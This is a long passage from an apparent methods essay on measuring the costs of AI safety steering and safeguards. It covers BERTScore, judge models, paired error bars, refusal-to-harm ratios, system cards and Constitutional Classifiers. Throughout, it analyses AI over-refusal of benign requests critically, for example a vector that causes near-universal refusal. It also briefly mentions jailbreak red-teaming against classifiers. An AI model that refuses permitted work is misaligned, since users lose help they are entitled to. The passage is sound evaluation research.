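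Another similarity measure, which compares one embedding for each whole answer, separated real from mismatched answers far better, at about 29% against 5%. It didn't distinguish the five models either, possibly because they were about equally good. Evaluations by three judge models also showed only small differences between them. The experiment therefore shows that a BERTScore of 86% means little by itself, but not that BERTScore would miss a large drop in quality.

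### When the reference is the unsteered answer

Most chat prompts have no reference answer, so researchers who steer models often use the unsteered model's answer instead. A perfect score then means that steering left the answer unchanged, including any mistakes.

If an unsteered model refuses to explain how to kill a Linux process and the steered model gives the right command, the similarity between their responses is low because the answer has improved. If both give the command but the steered model gets one digit of the process number wrong, the similarity is close to 1 even though the user stops the wrong program. A steered model might also give the right command with a different explanation and lose points only because its wording differs.

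*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) uses BERTScore to detect unwanted changes of topic when models are steered towards a particular grammatical tense or aspect. Among successfully steered outputs, the average similarity to the unsteered text was 0.56 when the model could write any sentence, 0.69 when it had to repeat a sentence and 0.77 when it had to convert one to another tense. With suitable care, the paper interprets these figures as a sign that open-ended tasks leave more room for the content to drift, and does not claim that the sentences got worse.

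*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026), which steers models towards emotions such as joy or fear, also compares steered answers with unsteered ones, using a single embedding for each answer. It adds ratings from judge models and three people. The steering is meant to change the answers, since an angry reply should differ from a neutral one, and a similarity score can't distinguish the intended change from damage.

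Safety research has used BERTScore more directly as a measure of quality. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, steered models that start from fully masked text and fill it in over many passes. At each pass, their method pushes the text away from a collection of unsafe examples. To measure usefulness on benign prompts, they used BERTScore to compare the output with reference completions, and also reported refusal rates and perplexity. BERTScore stayed between 0.508 and 0.515 as the steering strength rose from 2 to 128. Quality may have been stable over that range, or BERTScore may have been too insensitive to register a decline. We can't tell which without knowing what unrelated text would have scored.

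Similarity to the reference is an even riskier measure of quality when the reference is itself harmful. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B rewrite 60 offensive sentences with two prompts. One listed the harmful words and asked the model to change only those, and the other let it rewrite the whole sentence. Park showed both versions to 31 people without saying which was which. The full rewrite was the most popular choice for 39 sentences and the narrow edit for 15, with six undecided.

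On the 30 sentences for which Park reports BERTScore, however, the narrow edits scored higher, with an average similarity to the original of 0.911, compared with 0.862 for the full rewrites. Some of that extra similarity came from abuse the edits left in. In one case the narrow edit removed a swearword but kept the insult "You're a waste of space", and 25 of the 31 readers preferred the other version. Another narrow edit changed "That was a dumb comment" to "That was a thoughtful comment", which keeps nearly every word but reverses the criticism.

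Some readers preferred the narrow edits, and the reason they gave most often was that the full rewrite had changed too much, as when an accusation of lying became a polite request to clear up a misunderstanding. Similarity does detect that kind of failure. Park's results suggest measuring similarity separately from the remaining harm, since changing the weight given to each reversed the verdict. The narrow edit won 26 of the 30 comparisons on similarity alone, but seven on toxicity alone.

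### Allowing for ordinary variation

A chatbot that samples its words rarely writes the same answer twice, so two unsteered answers to the same prompt usually have a BERTScore below 1. Researchers can measure this variation by comparing two unsteered answers to each prompt and averaging the scores. When steered answers are compared with unsteered ones, their scores must fall clearly below this baseline before researchers can attribute the difference to steering.

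The mismatched answers that Krishnappa and colleagues used supply the other end of the scale. Putting the two together gives

relative shift = (F − S) / (F − M)

where F is the average similarity between two unsteered answers to the same prompt, S is the average between a steered and an unsteered answer, and M is the average between unsteered answers to different prompts. Suppose F is 0.91, S is 0.89 and M is 0.84. The relative shift is 0.02 / 0.07, or 0.29, so steering has moved the answers 29% of the way from ordinary variation to unrelated text. Someone who saw only the 0.89 might have thought that steering had cost 11 points.

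All the answers have to come from the same sampling settings, because a higher temperature makes unsteered answers differ more and lowers F. Many steering experiments always choose the most likely token, which leaves no variation to measure. In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026), for example, the unsteered models gave identical responses to all 328 prompts in three runs. With identical responses, F would be exactly 1, and a tiny edit that changed one early word and led to a different but equally good answer would seem to have a large effect.

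The noise floor corrects for rewording but not for BERTScore's low sensitivity to factual errors. If steering put a wrong dose into 5% of short answers and each mistake lowered that answer's score by 0.06, the average would fall by only 0.003. A relative shift near zero therefore means that the answers look about as similar as usual, but they could still contain more errors.

### What the alternatives cost

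Researchers who want to know whether answers got worse have three main alternatives.

| Measure | Cost | Known biases |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Very low; about 190 pairs a second on an older graphics card | Favours familiar wording; affected by length |
| Task accuracy | Low, if a test with an answer key exists | Counts badly formatted answers as wrong; covers only questions with a fixed answer |
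| Pairwise judge model | Moderate; two model calls per pair to cover both orders | May favour one position, longer answers or its own writing |
| Human readers | High; Park needed 1,860 judgements for 60 pairs | Readers differ in taste and may miss errors outside their expertise |

Task accuracy is the best protection against the wrong-dose problem, because a test of dosages would mark "ten" as incorrect. It can also reveal dramatic failures. *AlphaSteer* reports that CAST, a conditional steering method, failed every mathematics problem it was given. CAST also did very badly at arithmetic in Kwon and colleagues' tests.

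However, an answer's format can distort the result. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025), a study of jailbreak defences, counts any response in the wrong format as incorrect because the user asked for that format. Under this rule, a defence that makes a model add a sentence of caution could lower the model's accuracy score even if its answers were still right. Accuracy can also stay steady while other behaviour changes. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, usually moved by less than five points, although steering had made the models easier to jailbreak.

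A pairwise judge model is better suited to open-ended answers. It compares the steered and unsteered answers to a prompt and picks the better one, so it needs no reference answer. *TERM* (2026), which presents a jailbreak defence, reports the defended model's win rate against the undefended version on AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions. It also reports accuracy on arithmetic and MMLU. A win rate of 50% means the judge chose neither model more often overall. With 200 prompts the margin of error is about seven points, so a result of 46% would be no evidence of a decline. A win rate also does not measure the size of each difference. A model that is slightly better on 90 of 100 prompts and dangerously wrong on the other ten would still have a 90% win rate.

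Judge models have their own biases. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that they favour their own output and are swayed by the order of the answers. One of the three judges in Krishnappa and colleagues' study tended to give longer answers slightly higher marks for relevance. Showing the judge each pair in both orders deals with the order effect, and Park counted a judge's choice as a tie if it changed with the order. Having the judge compare two unsteered answers is another useful check, since any consistent preference there must come from the judge or the layout.

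*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) argues that researchers should compare an LLM judge's ratings with independent human ones as well as asking it the same question repeatedly, because a judge can be wrong in the same way every time. In Park's study, GPT-4o preferred the full rewrites overall, as people did, and agreed with the most popular human choice on 67% of the sentences where both had a clear favourite. But kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only about 0.07 because both usually chose the full rewrite. Judges did better in the 2025 study of long answers, though their rank correlations with human ratings were modest, at 0.42 for GPT-4o, 0.33 for Claude 3.5 and 0.32 for Gemini 2.0.

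Researchers still check the other measures against human judgment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) notes that automatic measures of long texts correlate weakly with human evaluation, but that human evaluation is slow and laborious. Park's study got more from each reader by also asking for the main reason behind their preference, which revealed that the two kinds of rewriting failed in different ways. For medical or legal answers, the readers would also need to know the subject, because a layperson might well prefer a clear, confident answer that recommends the wrong dose.

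### Where similarity is still useful

Similarity works best when the two texts are supposed to mean the same thing, as in translation or in a communication system that compresses a message and reconstructs it at the other end, where the original is the natural reference. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026) recommends BERTScore for checking such reconstructions because it tolerates paraphrase. It also recommends measuring whether the action succeeds if the receiver has to act on the message. A reconstruction of "Book a flight to Montreal tomorrow" that names the wrong city could score very well, but the booking would be wrong.

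In steering experiments, the closest equivalent is a selective method that should leave answers to benign prompts unchanged. If the model always chooses the most likely token and gives the same answer with and without steering, steering did no damage on that prompt and nobody has to judge the answer. Where the answers differ, BERTScore can sort them so that people read the most altered ones first. They should also read a random sample of the rest, because an answer whose only change is a wrong dose or process number would rank among the least altered.

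## How should harm reduction and its costs be compared?

Harm reduction, fluency and over-refusal have no common unit, so comparing them always involves a judgement about how much of one is worth how much of another. Researchers can report each change separately, plot harm reduction against fluency loss or over-refusal over a range of steering strengths, compare harm reduction at a fixed level of either, or combine all the measures into one score. Readers can weigh separate figures themselves, but they can easily overlook the weighting built into a single score.

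### Separate changes side by side

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports steering success and general usefulness separately for several methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Some standard methods steered slightly better than the paper's own method, SKOP, but they reduced the model's usefulness by 50% to 75%, while SKOP reduced it by less than 10%. Someone choosing by steering scores alone would have picked one of the most damaging methods.

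Harm reduction and its costs don't need to be weighed against each other when one method dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. On a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, the paper's method, PreSafe, refused 95.2% of harmful prompts and 8.8% of benign ones. R2D, an earlier method, refused 94.2% and 37.2% respectively. PreSafe therefore dominates R2D on these two measures and ranks higher however they are weighted.

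Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, turn this idea into a statistical procedure. They rank one text generation method above another only if it does at least as well, on average, under every scoring rule that is consistent with the individual measures. They then keep every method that no other method beats in this sense. Often several methods remain, and choosing among them requires judging which qualities matter more.

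### Curves over steering strengths

A result at one steering strength may reflect the strength more than the method. Suppose methods A and B have exactly the same trade-off. A researcher tests A at a strength that cuts unsafe responses by 10 points and adds 1 point of benign refusals, and B at a strength that cuts them by 20 points and adds 4. A looks gentler and B more powerful, although each could have produced the other's result at a different strength. A trade-off curve, which plots harm reduction against a side effect such as benign refusals at many strengths, would be the same for both methods.

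*Mind the Performance Gap* tested a single steering strength and calls for measuring the full curve across strengths. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a stress test of steering under deployment-like conditions, also uses one calibrated setting per method, as Yang and colleagues point out. Testing one setting per method can show whether that setting is fit for use, but not which method has the better trade-off.

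In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) drew curves for a task unrelated to safety. They steered two Gemma 2 models to mention an assigned concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while answering everyday instructions, and tested 500 concepts at 14 strengths. A language model graded each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. With every steering method, relevance fell steadily as the strength rose. The concept score mostly kept rising when they steered later layers, but it rose and then fell when they steered earlier ones. Raising the strength beyond that peak lowers both scores, so there is no reason to do it.

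Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on nearly the same task. They averaged eleven side effects, such as losses in fluency, mathematics and truthfulness, and plotted the average against the concept score. Any activation-steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also had more side effects.

The average gave all eleven side effects equal weight, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, more than 99.8% of draws had no rival that beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. When the draws favoured weights concentrated on a few side effects, this share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A-PSR had a stronger effect than the prompt but more side effects, so the choice between them depends on how much the extra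 effect is worth to the user.

Averaging the side effects is a particular problem for safety research. The methods ranked differently on false refusals than on most of the other side effects, sometimes in roughly the opposite order. Since false refusals made up only one eleventh of the average, a method could refuse many more benign requests and still score respectably. A separate curve for false refusals would avoid this.

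The curve also depends on the language of the prompts. For 13 methods on the smaller Gemma model, Yang and colleagues repeated the test with instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The effect on the concept score mostly carried over from English, but relevance fell more than in English for 11 methods, and fluency fell more for nine. With the basic difference-in-means vector, the fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58 points on the two-point scale.

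### Benefits at equal cost

A simpler alternative to a full curve is to adjust every method to the same level of side effects and compare the benefits. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, did this when steering towards personality traits such as sycophancy. For each method, they searched for steering strengths that gave coherence scores just above and just below a target, then interpolated between the two results.

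Their trade-off curves for two steering vectors cross, so which vector scores higher depends on the coherence level at which they are compared. On Qwen2.5 7B, with coherence held at 80 out of 100, a difference-in-means vector reached a trait score of 74.8, compared with 69.5 for a vector trained to make the desired replies more likely. When they matched coherence to that of prompting, the difference-in-means vector's score fell to 34.8 and the trained vector's to 51.8.

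For safety steering, a researcher might let the refusal rate on benign prompts rise by at most two points and then compare the rates of unsafe output. The researcher should base this limit on the intended use and set it before seeing the results. The researcher should also choose the steering strength on different prompts from those used for scoring. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions for each concept to choose the strength and the other half to score it. Yang and colleagues chose a single strength for each method on the same prompts they used for scoring, and acknowledge that this may make the results look better.

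### What single scores hide

AxBench ranks methods by the harmonic mean of its three grades, computed for each reply and then averaged:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any grade is zero. A reply with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one with grades of 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, although its ordinary average is 1.33. A method therefore can't make up for gibberish with a strong effect. But an otherwise perfect answer that never mentions the concept also scores zero, so a zero score doesn't show whether the steering did nothing or ruined the text.

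The formula can also give a higher score when one grade improves at the expense of another. On the smaller Gemma model, A-PSR scored 0.871 and prompting scored 0.731. When Heyman and Vandeputte, who developed A-PSR, looked at the three grades separately, they found that the gain came from mentioning the concept more and that the answers had become noticeably less relevant. *Steerable by Design* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the concept grade as the benefit and using the harmonic mean only for the two costs.

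Studies that use the same formula can still rank methods differently. In AxBench, sparse autoencoders scored 0.165 on average, compared with 0.894 for prompting. Wu and colleagues attribute the low score partly to poor labels for the autoencoders' features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same formula but concludes that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

Chen and colleagues summarise refusals with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall by the same formula as in BERTScore. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that are for harmful prompts. Precision therefore depends on the ratio of benign to harmful prompts in the test, which was 500 to 313 in their study. The last column of the table shows what F1 would be if the model refused the same shares of harmful and benign prompts but the test had ten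 benign prompts for every harmful one.

| DeepSeek 14B | Harmful refused | Benign refused | F1, 500 benign and 313 harmful | F1, 3,130 benign and 313 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.4% | 7.8% | 61.0% | 43.4% |
| R2D | 94.2% | 37.2% | 74.3% | 33.3% |

R2D scores higher than the other model in the published test and lower in the other test, although neither model's behavior changes. The ranking reverses at about four benign prompts per harmful one. This F1 score also gives no credit for a safe answer that isn't a refusal, such as one offering a harmless alternative.

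von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, proposed the perplexity-normalised effect size. It divides the change in how often a behaviour appears by the factor by which perplexity has grown. If steering raises a behaviour from 20% to 80% of replies and perplexity from 10 to 15, the result is 0.6 / 1.5, or 0.4. A method that raised the behaviour from 20% to only 60%, with no change in perplexity, would also get 0.4. The researchers calculate this ratio across positive and negative strengths and take the difference between its highest and lowest values. Because a single noisy result can distort those extremes, they first fit a smooth curve, assuming that the behaviour follows an S-shape and that log-perplexity grows with the square of the strength.

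They measured perplexity on 128 existing texts, so refusing benign requests doesn't affect the score. This matters for the highest score in their study, 1.00, which came from a vector built from examples of appropriate behaviour, meaning answers to harmless requests and refusals of toxic ones. On Mistral 7B, the vector could move compliance from almost never to almost always, whether or not the request was toxic. It controlled compliance extremely well but would have caused severe over-refusal if used as a safety measure.

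Subtracting side effects from benefits also loses information. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) steers models towards particular values and subtracts the effect on other values from the effect on the intended one. Each effect is the share of comparisons in which a judge thinks the steered reply puts more emphasis on the value, so 50% means no change. A method with 90% on the intended value and 70% on the others scores 20 points, the same as a method with 70% and 50%, which has no side effects.

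### One case worked through

Suppose a developer tests a steering method on 200 harmful and 500 benign prompts, using the same prompts before and after.

| Measure | Before | After | Prompts that changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses to 200 harmful prompts | 40 | 10 | 34 fixed, 4 newly unsafe | −15 points, give or take 5.7 |
| Refusals of 500 benign prompts | 10 | 25 | 17 new, 2 removed | +3 points, give or take 1.7 |
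| Perplexity of replies to benign prompts | 12.0 | 13.8 | | +0.14 in log terms |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. If the developer repeated the test many times with fresh prompts of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating them from the difference on each prompt. Here a harmful prompt counts as −1 if steering fixed the response, +1 if it made the response unsafe, and 0 if nothing changed. With a prompts counting +1 and b counting −1, out of n, the margin is

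1.96 × √( [ (a + b)/n − ((a − b)/n)² ] / n )

For the harmful prompts, (a + b)/n is 38/200, or 0.19, and (a − b)/n is −0.15. The margin is 1.96 × √((0.19 − 0.0225) / 200), which is 0.057, or 5.7 points. The true fall in the unsafe rate is therefore probably between 9.3 and 20.7 points, and the true rise in refusals between 1.3 and 4.7 points.

This is a paired interval. If the developer had treated the two runs as separate experiments, the margins would have been 6.3 and 2.3 points. Pairing narrows them because much of the uncertainty comes from which prompts are in the test. Some prompts are difficult for the model both with and without steering, and comparing each prompt with itself removes that shared difficulty. Pairing takes no extra work when both versions answer the same prompts, but it requires the results for individual prompts, so a reader who has only the two percentages can't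 calculate the interval.

If steering had no effect on benign refusals, each of the 19 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 2 would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. The four newly unsafe responses are worth reading individually because they aren't visible in the net change of −15 points.

Perplexity rises by 15%, from 12.0 to 13.8, which is a log difference of ln(13.8/12.0) = 0.14. The developer can calculate this log difference for each reply and put a paired interval around the average. But changes in content or length can also raise perplexity, so the increase is a reason to read the replies but doesn't prove that they are worse.

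### When the margin is too narrow

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Suppose the 500 benign prompts were 100 questions in five wordings each. A model that wrongly refuses one wording will often refuse the others, so the test contains less information than 500 independent prompts would. Miller describes a reading test with several questions per passage, where accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. If the standard error doubled here, the rise in refusals would be 3 points, give or take 3.4, and the developer couldn't rule out that steering had no effect on refusals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

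Garces Arias and colleagues found that 61.5% of the text-generation papers they analysed from 2024 had no statistical validation, up from 57.3% in 2022.

If the model samples its words, it may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Miller suggests running each prompt several times and averaging the results. In an example where prompts range evenly from very easy to very hard, two answers per prompt reduce the variance of the overall average by a third compared with one answer, and four reduce it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of prompts. Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute because it changes the behaviour being tested and may make the model always refuse or always answer a given prompt.

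Small counts need different methods. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual confidence intervals, which rely on a normal approximation, are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred prompts. They fail completely when the count is zero. If a steered model refuses none of 300 benign prompts, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the true refusal rate were certain to be zero. But a model with a true rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of refusing none of them, so the test can't confidently exclude rates up to about 1%. This limit is approximately three divided by the number of prompts.

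For the same reason, "no significant increase in refusals" isn't evidence that refusals stayed the same, because a small test may miss a large increase. A developer who wants to call the increase negligible should decide beforehand what counts as negligible and check that the whole interval falls below that limit. The worked example, whose interval ends at 4.7 points, passes with a limit of 5 points but fails with a limit of 2. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also fixes its limits in advance, and it compares two samples from the same unchanged model to check that the method doesn't detect a difference where none exists.

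### From test prompts to real requests

In the worked example, steering prevented 30 unsafe responses and added 15 refusals, or half a refusal for each unsafe response prevented. That ratio depends on the mix of prompts the developer chose to test, 200 harmful and 500 benign, and real traffic has a very different mix.

Suppose the model receives a million requests, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, and the rates from the test apply. A 15-point fall in the rate of unsafe answers to the 1,000 harmful requests would prevent 150 unsafe answers. A 3-point rise in the refusal rate for the 999,000 benign requests would add about 30,000 refusals, or about 200 for each unsafe answer prevented. Given the margins of error, steering could prevent about 93 to 207 unsafe answers and add about 13,000 to 47,000 refusals, so the ratio is quite uncertain.

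The ratio also depends on which benign requests steering affects. If the 500 test prompts were all borderline and steering doesn't affect ordinary requests, the 3-point rise in refusals applies only to borderline requests. If these make up 1% of benign traffic, there are about 10,000 of them, and steering adds about 300 refusals, or 2 for each unsafe answer prevented. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of harmful requests.

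| Harmful requests | Unsafe answers averted per million requests | Extra refusals per unsafe answer averted, if all benign requests are affected | The same, if only the borderline 1% are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15,000 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,500 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 150 | 200 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 2,000 | 20 |

The same test result can therefore support opposite decisions. A public service that sees few harmful requests might reject the method, while a developer who can limit it to a heavily abused feature might adopt it. The mix of prompts matters more here than any plausible improvement in the steering method.

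A developer needs a large test to show that steering doesn't affect ordinary requests. If 300 ordinary prompts produce no refusals, the true refusal rate could still be 1%. That rate would add almost 10,000 refusals per million requests and raise the ratio from 2 to nearly 70. To be confident that ordinary requests add no more refusals than borderline ones do (300 per million), the developer would need to see no refusals in about 10,000 ordinary prompts.

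The calculation also overstates the benefit if the unsteered model gives unsafe answers to the test prompts more often than to real harmful requests, which is often the case. People can also try again after a refusal. A determined attacker may eventually get the unsafe answer, and an ordinary user may lose only a few seconds rephrasing the question.

### Severity

Whether preventing one unsafe answer is worth 200 needless refusals depends on how harmful the answer would be. If each refusal wastes one minute of a user's time, 200 of them waste a little over three hours. Most people would accept that to keep someone from getting working instructions for a bomb, but probably not to prevent a swearword. The harm from a needless refusal also varies. A user who can't get a limerick loses little, but someone who can't find out whether two medicines are safe together may come to harm.

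Weighting responses by severity can reverse the result on the harmful prompts. Suppose the 34 responses that steering fixed were mild insults, and the four it made unsafe contained dangerous medical advice. If each of those four is as bad as 20 insults, steering removed 34 units of harm and added 80, even though the unsafe rate fell by three quarters.

Developers can report the break-even point, though no formula can supply these weights. In the main example, steering is worthwhile if preventing an average unsafe answer outweighs causing 200 needless refusals. Readers can then apply their own judgement and see the exact source of any disagreement.

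### A minimum report

A paper or company that claims to have made a model safer at little cost should provide at least the following:

- The number and source of the harmful, borderline and ordinary prompts, with an assurance that nobody used them to build the method or choose its strength.
- The unsafe rate before and after steering, the number of responses fixed and newly unsafe, and a paired interval. In the example, this is 20% to 5%, with 34 fixed and 4 newly unsafe, a change of −15 points, give or take 5.7.
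- The same figures for refusals, with ordinary and borderline prompts reported separately and partial refusals counted.
- The share of replies that are coherent, and any perplexity figures together with the scoring model and the text it scored.
- Accuracy on at least one task with an answer key, with refusals counted separately from wrong answers.
- The judge's error rates on human-labelled replies from both the steered and the unsteered model.
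- Results at several steering strengths, and the result of simply prompting the model to be careful.
- A breakdown of the fixed and newly unsafe responses by severity.
- The assumed share of harmful requests in use, and the number of extra refusals for each unsafe answer averted.
- A random sample of replies to benign prompts, before and after steering.

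## How do AI companies measure the cost of safeguards in use?

AI companies can measure refusals on requests from real users, which few academic researchers can do. The companies publish some results in system cards or model cards, the documents that describe how a developer tested a new model. These figures are hard to compare across companies, and they leave out several drawbacks of safeguards, such as having a weaker model answer some requests.

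### What the system cards report

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 defines over-refusal as refusing to respond to benign prompts. Its summary describes the rate as very low on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The card for the next version says that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests about sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The test used Mythos, so it doesn't cover benign requests that Fable's extra safeguards block.

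The main safety score in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policies forbid. It doesn't measure the cost of safeguards, since a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The test conversations resemble difficult cases from real use, including many that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI uses them because models were scoring near the maximum on an older, easier set. It warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

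The metric can also penalise a model for good behaviour. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hateful content, which OpenAI traced to requests to translate offensive text, a use its policies allow. Training the model to raise that score could have made it refuse legitimate translations.

Google DeepMind reports how safety results changed from an earlier model, without giving the rates themselves. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card gives each result as a rise or fall in percentage points against Gemini 3.0 Pro, and reports that unjustified refusals remain low. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card makes the same kind of comparison with Gemini 3.6 Flash, using only automated tests. If three releases in a row each lowered unjustified refusals by one percentage point, a reader couldn't tell whether the rate had fallen from 4% to 1% or from 20% to 17%.

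Anthropic reports a very low rate of over-refusal, OpenAI a "not_unsafe" score and Google a one-point change, so these results can't be ranked against each other. Even if all three reported a plain refusal rate, their prompts, judges and policies would still differ.

Comparing versions from one company is easier but can still mislead. OpenAI says its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards, so a comparison is more reliable when both figures come from the same card. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests safety at the lowest reasoning setting, which covers most use, and ability at the highest. The results therefore don't show how much safety and ability a user gets at the same setting.

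System cards can also change after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised its alignment section six days later, adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting. Methods may also differ in the latest cards for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed public measurements are of a classifier that checks requests and replies and blocks those it flags as harmful. The classifier doesn't steer the model, so the replies it lets through are what the model would have written without it. Its main drawbacks are therefore mistaken blocks and extra computing.

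In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic built such a system. They wrote a list of forbidden and permitted topics, called a constitution, and had a language model generate examples of both. They used the examples to train one classifier that checks requests and another that checks each reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

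Their prototype prioritized security. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, no participant found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it unusable.

Sharma and colleagues built the improved version by adding many more examples of harmless topics and setting limits on mistaken blocks before choosing the classifiers' thresholds. One limit capped extra refusals at half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. The improved method refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic under the prototype's rules. When the rules were narrowed to cover only chemical weapons, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and the success rate of jailbreak attempts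 fell from 86% to below 5%. The widely quoted 0.38 figure therefore reflects both a narrower task and a better classifier.

The 0.38-point increase comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic describes it as not statistically significant. However, the published error bars treat the guarded and unguarded systems as separate experiments, although both received the same conversations. If the classifiers only added refusals and never removed any, the formula for paired data gives an increase of 0.38 points, give or take 0.17, which is small but statistically significant.

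Users who ask about chemistry fared worse than the average suggests.

| Prompts | Blocked by the chemical-weapons classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% |

The first two figures count only refusals beyond the model's own. A chemistry conversation was about nine times as likely to get an extra refusal as a random one, and the classifiers blocked about a quarter of the advanced exam questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of security, which suggests that the smaller ones were too weak at chemistry to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

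Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They based this on Anthropic's public prices, not on measurements from the company's machines. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average reply about 600. The classifiers processed all of this text but generated almost none, so most of the added cost came from processing the input a second time with a cheaper model. The percentage would be different for a service with short questions and long answers.

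### The successor's lower refusal rate

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer system. They first replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. This makes it harder to hide a dangerous answer in code words that look innocent on their own. They then reduced the computation needed by having a small classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

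In the final version, the first check was a linear probe, which computed a harm score from the guarded model's own activations, much like the triggers in selective steering. The probe added almost no compute because the model had already computed the activations. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system used a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block.

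A classifier that checks every token has many chances to make a mistake. If each token in a harmless 1,000-token reply had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering a false alarm, the classifier would cut short 9.5% of such replies. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word is unlikely to stop a reply.

| System | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
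|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 |
| Small, then large classifier | 0.036% | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 0.050% | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, which would be a fall of 87%. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the fall from that figure is about a third. The final version also refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones. These comparisons are rough because the systems guarded different Claude models.

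The paper gives two accounts of how the final rate was measured. The main text describes a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in which a system normally labels live traffic without acting on it. The caption to the comparison of all four systems refers to the first week after deployment. The two methods could produce different rates, because users who are actually blocked may rephrase the request and trigger the classifier again.

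The table's security ranking is also less certain than it appears. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per 1,000, which is higher than the older design's 0.0187. The final version may well be the most secure, but one vulnerability is too little data to establish that.

The 3.5% figure is a share of the computing the older classifiers needed, not of the computing needed to run the model. If the older classifiers added 23.7% to the model's computing, the new ones add about 0.8%, which fits the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's summary.

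### Grading the answer instead of the refusal

With blocking, the user gets either the whole answer or none of it. OpenAI used to train its models in a similar way, to either comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend. In 2025, it trained GPT-5 with a different method, which it calls safe-completions. According to the GPT-5 card, this training focuses on whether the answer is safe and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety policy.

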